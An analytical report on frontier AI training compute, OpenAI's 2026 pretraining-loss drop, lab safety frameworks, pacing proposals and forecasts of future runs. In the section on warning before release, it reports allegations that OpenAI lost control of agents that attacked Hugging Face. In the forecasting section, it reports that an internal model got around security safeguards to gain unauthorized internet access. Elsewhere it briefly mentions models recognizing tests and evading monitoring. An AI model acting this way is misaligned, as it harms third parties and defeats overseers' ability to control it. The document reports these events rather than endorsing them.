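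Neither company published the compute behind its curve, so for now any comparison of loss with compute has to use the outside estimates. Raschka says he would still love to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of dates.

### A break in February 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out the company's newest internal model. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.1 takes four and a half years at the slower rate and less than eight months at the faster one.

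The exact ratio is less certain than the acceleration. Thirteen models is a small sample for estimating two slopes and a breakpoint, and the second line is fitted only to models from a single year.

Progress during the slow period was also uneven. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-4, from almost three years earlier. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025. OpenAI then returned to smaller models, and the loss rose. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026, and in April GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5. So part of the apparent acceleration was OpenAI getting back to a loss it had reached 14 months earlier.

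A rough calculation suggests that the total fall in loss since GPT-4 was not unusually large for the compute that OpenAI added. In published scaling laws, reducible loss (the part that more training can remove) is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15 to −0.18. If GPT-4's roughly eightfold increase in compute over GPT-3.5 explains the whole drop from 0.99 to 0.91, the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code would be about 0.69 to 0.73, and Astra's 45-fold increase over GPT-4 would bring the loss down to about 0.82. If algorithms also improved 2.8-fold a year, the rate that Ho and colleagues found, the predicted loss drops to between 0.76 and 0.81.

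That is close to where OpenAI ended up. The calculation is fragile, because it applies exponents from web text to code and relies on a very uncertain estimate of GPT-3.5's compute. If GPT-3.5 used a third of GPT-4's compute instead of an eighth, compute alone would predict a loss of about 0.72 for Astra. OpenAI also expected to reach 0.68 to 0.70, which hints that the true floor is lower than 0.69. A lower floor would leave more for compute to explain. Either way, the level that OpenAI reached in 2026 looks fairly ordinary. The timing is strange, because the improvement came all at once after three years with almost none, apart from GPT-4.5.

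### Why did the loss fall so suddenly?

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI released a backlog of research improvements. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. After solving its pretraining problems, it applied two years of research at once in Spud, in about March 2026, and then scaled up in a few quick steps. By gw's estimate, five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2. The largest training runs usually last three or four months, so there was time for another.

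gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, only that it is the default explanation that others have to beat, and complains that METR's analysis left it out. The explanation fits what is known about OpenAI's hardware. Its total computing power grew more than eightfold between the GPT-4.5 and Astra runs, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that Spud drew on about two years of research. GPT-4.5 fits less well, because OpenAI did manage to train a much larger model during the supposed failure. But it then built its next products on smaller ones, so most of what it had learned about pretraining could still have gone unused.

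Another possible explanation is that AI sped up the research, but the estimated effect is too small. OpenAI's models could do much more useful programming and experimental work by early 2026 than a year before. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made engineering 1.6 times as fast at AI companies but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Research also needs other kinds of labour, as well as compute for experiments. Even a doubling of research speed would not make loss fall seven times as fast. Also, much of the research behind the early-2026 models must have happened in 2024 and 2025, when the tools were weaker.

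Better data or algorithms could also lower loss without more compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much each mattered by combining model designs and public training data from different years between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models with up to 1e19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

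This makes a sudden algorithmic leap less necessary as an explanation, since ordinary gains add up to a lot if a lab saves them for two or three years. But Patel and Han's result may not carry over to frontier models. They think careful data selection probably matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb a lot of mediocre text. They also think better designs helped mainly by making very large runs possible, a benefit that a test on small models can't measure.

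Finally, the break may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries about this, and that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact. A small sample makes each value noisy, but every model predicts the same text, so an unusually hard or easy passage affects all of them and much of the noise cancels.

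Using code is a more serious problem, because labs have been training their models on more and more of it. A model could get better at predicting OpenAI's code without getting much better at predicting anything else. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He measured their loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, using only text from after the models' training data ended. The three measures were strongly correlated, and his results hardly changed with the one he used. This suggests that code is a reasonable measure in general, but it doesn't rule out a sharp change in OpenAI's training mix in early 2026.

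OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024, and its chart may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer split code into 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. This could have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the flat part of the curve too flat, but it can't have caused a drop that began two years later.

OpenAI's backlog best explains the timing, and part of that backlog was ordinary algorithmic progress. AI assistance may have contributed, but the curve can be explained without it. The next few models should help distinguish the two explanations, because a backlog runs out while help from AI should keep growing. Loss has continued to decline so far, and OpenAI's internal model has a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Pachocki also thinks another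 burst of pretraining advances could come as early as 2027, partly thanks to AI.

### Benchmark scores sped up in a different year

If loss determined what models can do, benchmark scores should also have accelerated in February 2026. The best broad measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150.

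Epoch AI found that the highest score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models, and by 14 points a year after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. A separate Epoch AI analysis estimates that the pace of improvement rose by 90%, starting in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, again because of reasoning models. OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat at the time.

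OpenAI's score on the index did not accelerate comparably when OpenAI's loss started to fall. The score rose from 142.7 with o1 in December 2024 to 153.3 with GPT-5.2 a year later, or 10.8 points a year. It then rose to 161.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, or 13.5 points a year. The second rate is 1.25 times the first, but each score is uncertain by two or three points, so the true rate may not have changed. A seven-fold acceleration would have added more than 40 points in the seven months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

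Nobody knows how much the index rises for a given fall in loss, so a break in one measure needn't produce an equal break in the other. Reinforcement learning on a new base model also takes time, so some of the benefit may show up later. And these scores end before Astra's release in September. But the half-year after the break is enough to show that the index doesn't simply follow loss.

Anthropic's scores do seem to have risen faster more recently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information from the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the speed-up.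 Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

The pseudonymous LessWrong commenter nostalgebraist suggests a simpler reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If each lab sped up only once, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may explain both accelerations, and Anthropic would have adopted it later. AI research assistants weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration. OpenAI's roughly steady pace through July 2026 also fits this reading, since AI assistance should have sped up both labs.

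A larger model could also explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a single jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump with no change in slope. If dprkay is right, the larger model raised Anthropic's scores once, and something else made them rise faster afterward.

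### Same pretraining, very different models

The most direct test compares models with about the same pretraining loss. Labs have released several such pairs, and in each pair the later model is much better. The table uses Epoch's scores.

| Earlier and later model | Months apart | Pretraining loss | Index scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 1 | same base model | 133.1 and 139.7 | 6.6 |
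| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | practically identical | 130.0 and 141.8 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 7 | practically identical | 128.8 and 142.7 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 11 | about the same | 128.8 and 147.1 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 | 14 | about the same | 137.6 and 158.7 | 21.0 |

Epoch recalculates the index as new results come in, so scores for the same model can differ between sources. Lorica gives 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, which makes the gap 22 points instead of 18.

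Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called 3.6, in October 2024, between the original 3.5 and 3.7. It scored 134.3, about 4 points above the original, and 3.7 added about 7.5 more. All three models have practically identical losses. DeepSeek offers the clearest comparison, because R1 shares V3's base model and came out less than a month later. R1 gained 6.6 points over V3, about half of what the frontier gains in a year.

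GPT-4.5 and o3 are an even more striking pair, because the model with the worse loss scored higher. OpenAI used about ten times GPT-4's compute on GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than any of its other models at the time. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released o3, which had a much weaker base, with a loss close to GPT-4o's. Yet o3 scored 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5), while GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 (134.9 to 139.4).

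Pretraining loss doesn't reflect these gains because labs measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Reasoning at length doesn't lower it, since a model predicting the next token of existing text has no chance to work on a problem first.

These cases show that capabilities can jump without a jump in pretraining, but the gains may still have taken more compute, because reinforcement learning uses compute too. For example, xAI trained Grok 4 with about 1.4 times Grok 3's total compute, and the increase went into reinforcement learning. The index score rose from 139.1 for Grok 3 to 146.9 for Grok 4. Epoch may have scored a version of Grok 3 that answers without reasoning at length, so part of the gain could come from longer reasoning.

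### How many points does compute buy?

Isolating the effect of pretraining compute requires models that differ in size and little else. Meta's Llama families come close, because Meta trained the models in each family by similar methods on about the same amount of text, which makes compute roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

| Models compared | Increase in compute | Gain in index | Gain per tenfold increase |
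|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | 10x | 15.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 8.8x | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B to 405B | 5.8x | 3.5 | 5 |

Each tenfold increase in compute seems to add fewer points as models get larger, although the last gain is small enough to be mostly noise. A reasonable range for frontier models is 5 to 11 points per tenfold increase. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the compute of GPT-4 and scored 11 points more, the top of this range, but OpenAI had also had two years to improve its methods. The cheaper GPT-4.1 got almost the same score as GPT-4.5.

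Training compute for frontier models grows about fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. At 5 to 11 points per order of magnitude, this should add about 3 to 8 points a year, but the frontier has gained 14. Larger pretraining runs would then explain between a quarter and a little over half of recent progress. For OpenAI, whose compute has grown threefold a year since GPT-4, the share would be about a sixth to a little over a third.

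Ivanov reached a similar result by a different method. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's index score from its base model's loss and its release date. With loss held constant, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of their progress (95% interval: 35% to 75%) came from something other than a lower pretraining loss.

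The other 48% is an upper limit on the contribution of pretraining compute, because better data and algorithms also lower loss. Ivanov isn't sure that his result applies to closed models. For instance, open-weight developers can train on the output of stronger closed models, which may make their later training unusually productive. OpenAI's record points to an even smaller share for pretraining. Its models' index score rose by 32 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5, and 21 of those points came after GPT-4.5, which already had about the same loss as GPT-5.5.

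Any split between gains from pretraining and gains from later training is somewhat artificial. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and later training as letting it use that knowledge. R1's improvement over V3 counts here as a gain from reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek could not have got the same result by applying the same training to a much weaker model.

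## How much warning does a large jump leave?

People outside a lab usually find out what a new model can do when the lab releases it, often months after the lab's own staff. Until then, outsiders' best guide is earlier models. A large jump in training compute skips the sizes in between, so outsiders get less warning than they would from several small steps to the same amount of compute. The lab's staff can get more warning, but only if they test the model during training.

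### Who can notice a new ability, and when

| Stage | What outsiders can see | Who can notice a new ability |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster ready | Buildings and power supply | Nobody, because there is no model yet |
| Training | Very little | Staff who test unfinished versions |
| Later training and internal use | Leaks and occasional disclosures | The lab's staff and any evaluators it lets in |
| Release | The model itself | Everyone |

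The hardware is hard to hide because large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in one cluster and a lot of power, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out. By December 2025, for example, nine months before Astra came out, OpenAI's Abilene site had about the capacity the model needed. But a cluster only shows how large a run could be, not what the resulting model will be able to do.

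During training, a lab regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's current parameters. Staff can test these, but the results tend to understate what a finished model with the same compute could do, because the lab chose the model's size and training schedule for the full run. A checkpoint also needs some further training before it can attempt long tasks, so a quick test may miss an ability that this training would bring out.

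Labs can use a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before its release. Anthropic's internal model from August 2026 was still unreleased in December, when the company published the model's scores, 机器之心 reported. Staff may already be using such models to build the next ones.

Harm can also begin before release. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The attorney general alleges that the company lost control of AI agents at least 80 times in testing, and that in July hundreds of them spent over two days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models.

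Even after release, public tests may not show how large a jump was. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours on a task, near the limit of what METR could measure. Public benchmarks also can't show how much a model speeds up AI research inside the lab that built it.

One way to get more warning is to involve outside evaluators earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of them ongoing access similar to an employee's. They are supposed to assess the training process as well as finished models, so they could notice a new ability months before the public does.

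### Three steps of fivefold or one of 125-fold

Suppose two labs each have a model trained with 1 unit of compute. Lab A releases a new model every year, each trained with five times the compute of the last, and reaches 125 units after three years. Lab B releases nothing until the end of the third year, when it releases a model trained with 125 units. Both labs averaged fivefold growth a year, so neither has any excess growth.

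Suppose a model trained with 125 units of compute succeeds 80% of the time at each of two tasks. Performance on the first improves as steeply as three-digit addition did in GPT-3, where −ln(success rate) fell as compute to the power −0.94. Performance on the second improves more gradually, with an exponent of −0.3.

| Year | Lab A's newest model | Steep ability at A | Gradual ability at A | Lab B's newest model | Steep ability at B | Gradual ability at B |
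|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 39% | 1 | 0% | 39% |
| 1 | 5 | 1% | 56% | 1 | 0% | 39% |
| 2 | 25 | 36% | 70% | 1 | 0% | 39% |
| 3 | 125 | 80% | 80% | 125 | 80% | 80% |

Lab A's customers see the steep ability succeed 1% of the time, then 36%, so they have a year or two to prepare. Lab B's customers get no warning, because its old model would succeed only about once in a billion attempts, too rarely for any practical test to detect. The gradual ability surprises them much less, since Lab B's old model already managed it 39% of the time.

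Lab B's staff could get more warning by testing checkpoints during training. If the final run lasts 120 days at a constant speed, it passes 5 units on day 5 and 25 units on day 24. Assuming each checkpoint is as good as a finished model with the same compute, staff could watch the steep ability rise from 1% to 80% in under four months, while Lab A's customers would see the same progress over two years.

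Lab B's customers would also learn something from Lab A's models, although two models with the same compute can have quite different abilities. Most tenfold steps have been like this, bringing a lab to a scale that people had already seen elsewhere. A large jump by the leading lab leaves the least warning, because people have not yet seen a model at that scale.

### How many tests the early frameworks required

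Several labs once tied safety tests to growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more operations. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published as a draft that December, required them after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning.

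A jump of *R* contains ln(*R*) / ln(interval) intervals, and rounding down gives the number of tests on the way. The table applies this to a hundredfold jump, assuming that algorithms have not changed since the last model and that the run again lasts 120 days at a constant speed.

| Framework | Interval | Tests on the way | Multiples of the old compute | Day of each test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2x | 6 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 2, 5, 10, 19, 38, 77 |
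| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | 3 | 4, 16, 64 | 5, 19, 77 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6x | 2 | 6, 36 | 7, 43 |

Testing the finished model adds one test to each total. If the lab's methods had also become three times as efficient, the jump in effective compute would be 300-fold and each rule would require one or two extra tests. OpenAI once planned in hundredfold steps. Online notes titled *GPT 4.5* quote its staff describing each whole version number as "a 100x increment".

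The tests cluster at the start of training, when the model passes a new multiple of the previous model's compute every few days. OpenAI's rule would put half of them in the first ten days. This is a problem if a thorough test takes weeks, because more tests would come due before it finished.

Safety margins deal with the gaps between tests. Without a margin, a model could pass a test at 16 times the old compute and become dangerous at 17 times. Labs therefore designed their tests to raise an alarm early. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin, meaning that a model that passed should need at least six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. In general, the margin has to satisfy:

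safety margin ≥ testing interval × growth while the test is under way

If a lab tests a model each time its training compute grows fourfold, and its safety margin allows for sixfold growth between tests, compute can grow by half while staff finish the next test and respond. In the 120-day run, staff would have about two days from the start of the test at 4 times the old compute, ten days at 16 times, and 38 days at 64 times. If each test took two weeks, the lab would have to pause or slow the run for the first two tests.

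A margin also has to be small enough that the lab can measure the earlier model's success rate. For the steep ability in the example, if a model succeeds 80% of the time, one with a sixth of the compute succeeds 30% of the time, so a lab could set its alarm at 30%. A lab that tested only before and after a hundredfold jump would need a hundredfold margin. The earlier model would then succeed about once in 20 million attempts, which is too rare to use as an alarm threshold.

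### Why the compute triggers faded

The later frameworks rely much less on compute. Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger in its October 2024 version, but measured the increase with automated tests in risky areas and allowed six months between checks for fine-tuning gains. Its February 2026 version is organized around risk reports every three to six months. OpenAI dropped the twofold rule in April 2025 and tied testing to deployment instead, covering every frontier model it plans to release and any internal agent that substantially advances the frontier. In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its sixfold interval with regular tests of its most powerful models and tests of any model that might be far more capable than earlier ones.

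The likely reason is that compute had become a poor guide to when a model needed testing. xAI trained Grok 4 with only 1.4 times Grok 3's compute, too little to trigger even a twofold rule based on raw operations, yet Grok 4 was much more capable. Effective compute should capture such gains, but it is hard to measure. Epoch AI's 80% interval for yearly efficiency gains runs from twofold to fiftyfold, so two careful labs could disagree about whether a model had passed a fourfold threshold.

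These changes let a lab run fewer tests over a large jump. A lab can comply with a rule tied to deployment by testing only the finished model, whereas OpenAI's old rule would have required seven tests for a hundredfold jump.

Anthropic now also tracks how fast its models improve. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the company's July 2026 policy. Anthropic meets it if capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI research assistance is a plausible cause. Acceleration from a jump in compute alone would not count. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

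### Fixed legal thresholds

Some laws apply once a model passes a fixed amount of compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and developers have two weeks to notify the European Commission after they reach that level or learn that they will. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, a total that includes later fine-tuning.

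A large jump can take a lab past both the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP and California's threshold of 1e26 FLOP in a single training run. A lab whose last model used 5e24 FLOP is below both thresholds, and a hundredfold jump takes it to 5e26. Grok 3 passed 1e26 in one step from Grok-2's 3e25, before California's law existed. Both laws take planned compute into account, so a developer can have duties before the run ends, but a lab that passes both thresholds at once has no experience of meeting those duties.

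Fixed thresholds also become less useful as algorithms improve. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, with less than 1e26 FLOP. backslashN calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, involves publishing algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that secret projects would be easier than expected under Plan A, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov is less pessimistic because he guesses that a model as good as Fable 5.0 would still take about 1e26 FLOP, even with the newest methods.

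### Pachocki's common limits

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that labs agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One example he gave was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). Pachocki doesn't know which new abilities the next fall in loss will bring. He also expects models to become better at recognizing tests, which would make the tests less reliable when labs need them most.

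A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute because it covers progress from better algorithms as well as from more compute. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who thinks loss is a much better basis for pacing for this reason. A limit on loss also restricts where a jump ends, however many steps the lab takes.

The labs' current loss figures aren't comparable, so they can't support a common limit. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, so its loss per token would look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. This seems fixable, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent group could easily assemble a shared set of test text. Dividing the total loss on that text by its number of characters would then remove most of the tokenizer's effect.

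Kaplan welcomed the proposal but found problems with using loss as the limit, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The most serious is that pretraining loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. OpenAI's models also improved enormously during the years when their loss hardly changed, which supports his point.

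Kaplan also thinks that labs could easily make their loss look worse without making the model any weaker. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but a lab might have honest reasons to change its tokenizer or training objective, and it could be hard to say whether such a change counted as cheating.

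A limit on pretraining could lead labs to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

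These objections are good reasons to add other limits, but weaker reasons to reject a limit on loss. Larsen and colleagues concede most of them and still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry that today's base models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further reinforcement learning, and that such a researcher could then find ways to build smarter systems while staying within the limit.

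### Amodei's voluntary steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls for laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and the overall pace of frontier AI development (Amodei, 2026). He has taken some steps without waiting for legislation. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

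The step that most affects training compute is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no safety incident prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects.

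Another step adds time for testing between training and internal use. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Two weeks is enough to run prepared tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result.

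OpenAI has slowed down too. Its leaders wrote on November 30 that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, according to The Rupture Brief.

Some critics think all this is much too modest. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international deal.

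### Does a pause cause a larger jump later?

A lab that stops training larger models can keep buying chips and finding better algorithms. When the pause ends, it can apply all of these gains at once. If compute or efficiency ordinarily grows by a factor *g* each year and the pause lasts *T* years, the next jump can be larger by a factor of *g*^*T*.

| Length of pause | Extra jump from compute alone | Extra jump including better algorithms |
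|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| Six months | 2.2x | 3.7x |
| One year | 5x | 14x |
| Two years | 25x | about 200x |

The middle column assumes compute grows fivefold a year, and the last adds the 2.8-fold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues found. Both assume that the lab's chips and research grow at the usual pace during the pause. This is a worst case, because a lab that expected a long pause might buy fewer chips.

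By this arithmetic, Anthropic's delay is too short to matter much. Nesov guesses that the delayed run will use five times as much compute as Fable 5.0, and six weeks of growth would account for only a factor of 1.2.

Longer pauses raise a more serious concern. Larsen and colleagues point out that labs under a limit on loss would still have a reason to look for better algorithms, and Lorica reports that Anthropic raised the same problem. Someone could steal or leak the methods that labs found but hadn't used. If the limit ended or a lab broke it, a lab might quickly reach nearly the level it would have reached without the limit.

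OpenAI's recent history suggests that this kind of catch-up is possible. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that its pretraining loss began to fall sharply in early 2026, after years of little change. A backlog probably caused the drop, and if so, OpenAI used up much of it within months. But the loss ended up roughly where OpenAI's growth in compute would have predicted, so the stall seems to have delayed the improvement without making it larger.

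Larsen and colleagues say a pause that ends in a jump is harmful only if the harm from faster progress afterward outweighs the benefit of the time gained before the jump. That time is worth more if people use it well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he thinks today's models are worth studying.

Other measures have the same problem as limits on loss. If a lab moves chips from capabilities research to other work, it builds up compute that it can later move back. If it delays deployment, it builds up unreleased capabilities. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on better pretraining algorithms to reduce the backlog, though this would be harder to verify than a cap on training runs.

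Labs could also lift a limit gradually. After a two-year pause, a lab with 25 times its old compute could train and test a model at five times the old level before training one at 25 times. It would have to commit to this in advance, because a lab that had fallen behind would be tempted to make the whole jump at once.

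## How can the next jump be forecast?

Outsiders can estimate how much larger a lab's next record run will be by counting past steps, extending the growth trend, adding up the chips the lab could use, or tracking its finances and statements. For OpenAI, these methods suggest that the next record will use roughly three times Astra's compute, with about a one in nine chance of a tenfold step. Past forecasts of single runs have mostly been too high, even when labs' total computing power grew as fast as expected.

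### Counting past steps

The simplest way to forecast the next step is to take a group of similar past steps and use the share that reached a given size as the probability. Of the 20 steps between record language models since GPT-3, 12 were at least threefold, three were at least tenfold, and none reached thirtyfold. A count of zero doesn't make the chance zero, so statisticians often add half a success and half a failure to each count. This gives chances of 60% (12.5 / 21), 17% and 2%.

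The six labs made their three tenfold steps in about 24 lab-years, or one per eight lab-years. At that rate, six labs together should average 0.75 such steps a year, and the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.75), or 53%. No lab is known to have made one since February 2025, and a gap that long would occur about a quarter of the time at this rate.

The method's main weakness is that its forecast depends on which past models are chosen for comparison. As Transformer noted, a forecaster who had looked only at OpenAI's whole-numbered GPT models would have expected another hundredfold increase for GPT-5, which turned out to use less training compute than GPT-4.5. The method also ignores a lab's present circumstances, so it gives the same forecast for a lab that has just opened a huge data centre as for one with no spare chips.

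### Extending the trend

A forecaster can instead assume that a lab's compute grows steadily between records. The inputs are a yearly growth factor *g* and the time *t* in years from the last record to the next one:

expected scale-up ratio = *g*^*t*

OpenAI's compute has grown about threefold a year since GPT-4, while compute for frontier language models as a group has grown fivefold a year. Those rates give the following ratios relative to Astra.

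| Release of OpenAI's next record model | At threefold a year | At fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 1.7x | 2.2x |
| September 2027 | 3x | 5x |
| March 2028 | 5.2x | 11x |
| September 2028 | 9x | 25x |

The date of the next jump matters at least as much as the growth rate, and it is hard to predict. OpenAI's record language models have come out 3 to 30 months apart. Safety decisions now affect the timing too, as with Anthropic's delayed training run. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pause in September came after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access.

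Even with the right date, the trend is unreliable for predicting a single step. At fivefold a year, it would have predicted a 7.5-fold step to GPT-3, which was 165-fold, and an 11-fold step to Astra, which was 4.3-fold. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was close to the trend. The trend is more useful for forecasting several years ahead, when fast and slow steps average out.

### Adding up the chips

The capacity method starts with the hardware:

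training compute = chips × speed × utilization × time × share given to the run

OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas is a good example because OpenAI trained Astra there and outsiders can follow its construction. Epoch AI projected that the site would have the equivalent of 1 million H100s by November 2026, each performing about 1e15 operations a second. The other inputs below are judgements based on earlier large runs.

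| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site capacity in H100s | 800,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Share given to the run | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Utilization | 30% | 35% | 45% |
| Length of run in days | 90 | 120 | 180 |
| Training compute in FLOP | 9.3e26 | 2.7e27 | 7.0e27 |
| Multiple of Astra's compute | 1.0x | 2.9x | 7.4x |

The low case allows for construction delays and for OpenAI using half the site to serve customers or run experiments. The resulting training compute would only match Astra's. The high case requires OpenAI to use the entire site to train one model for six months. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would double every figure in the last two rows.

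A run that starts at the end of 2026 and takes 120 days could lead to a release in mid-2027, about nine months after Astra. In nine months, training compute would grow 2.3 times at a trend of threefold a year and 3.3 times at fivefold, so the central case is in line with the trend.

A tenfold step in 2027 would be much harder. Epoch projects that no site OpenAI uses will be larger than Abilene until January 2028, when Stargate UAE should reach the equivalent of 2 million H100s. OpenAI could link Abilene with Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which the companies share. Together, the three sites should have the equivalent of about 2.6 million H100s by February 2027. At 35% utilization, they could do 9.5e27 FLOP in 120 days, ten times Astra's total, but only if nobody used them for anything else.

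Construction plans also change. Lee wrote in December 2025 that Epoch expected the Wisconsin site to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027. Based on Lee's figures for Atlanta, that would take about 3.6 million H100 equivalents. Epoch's later projections for Wisconsin end in February 2027 at 890,000 H100 equivalents, enough for about 55 runs a month.

Some large clusters may also be unknown to outsiders. Pilz and colleagues estimated that their public dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs with the computing power of about 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. Shipment figures don't show which lab will use the chips, or for what.

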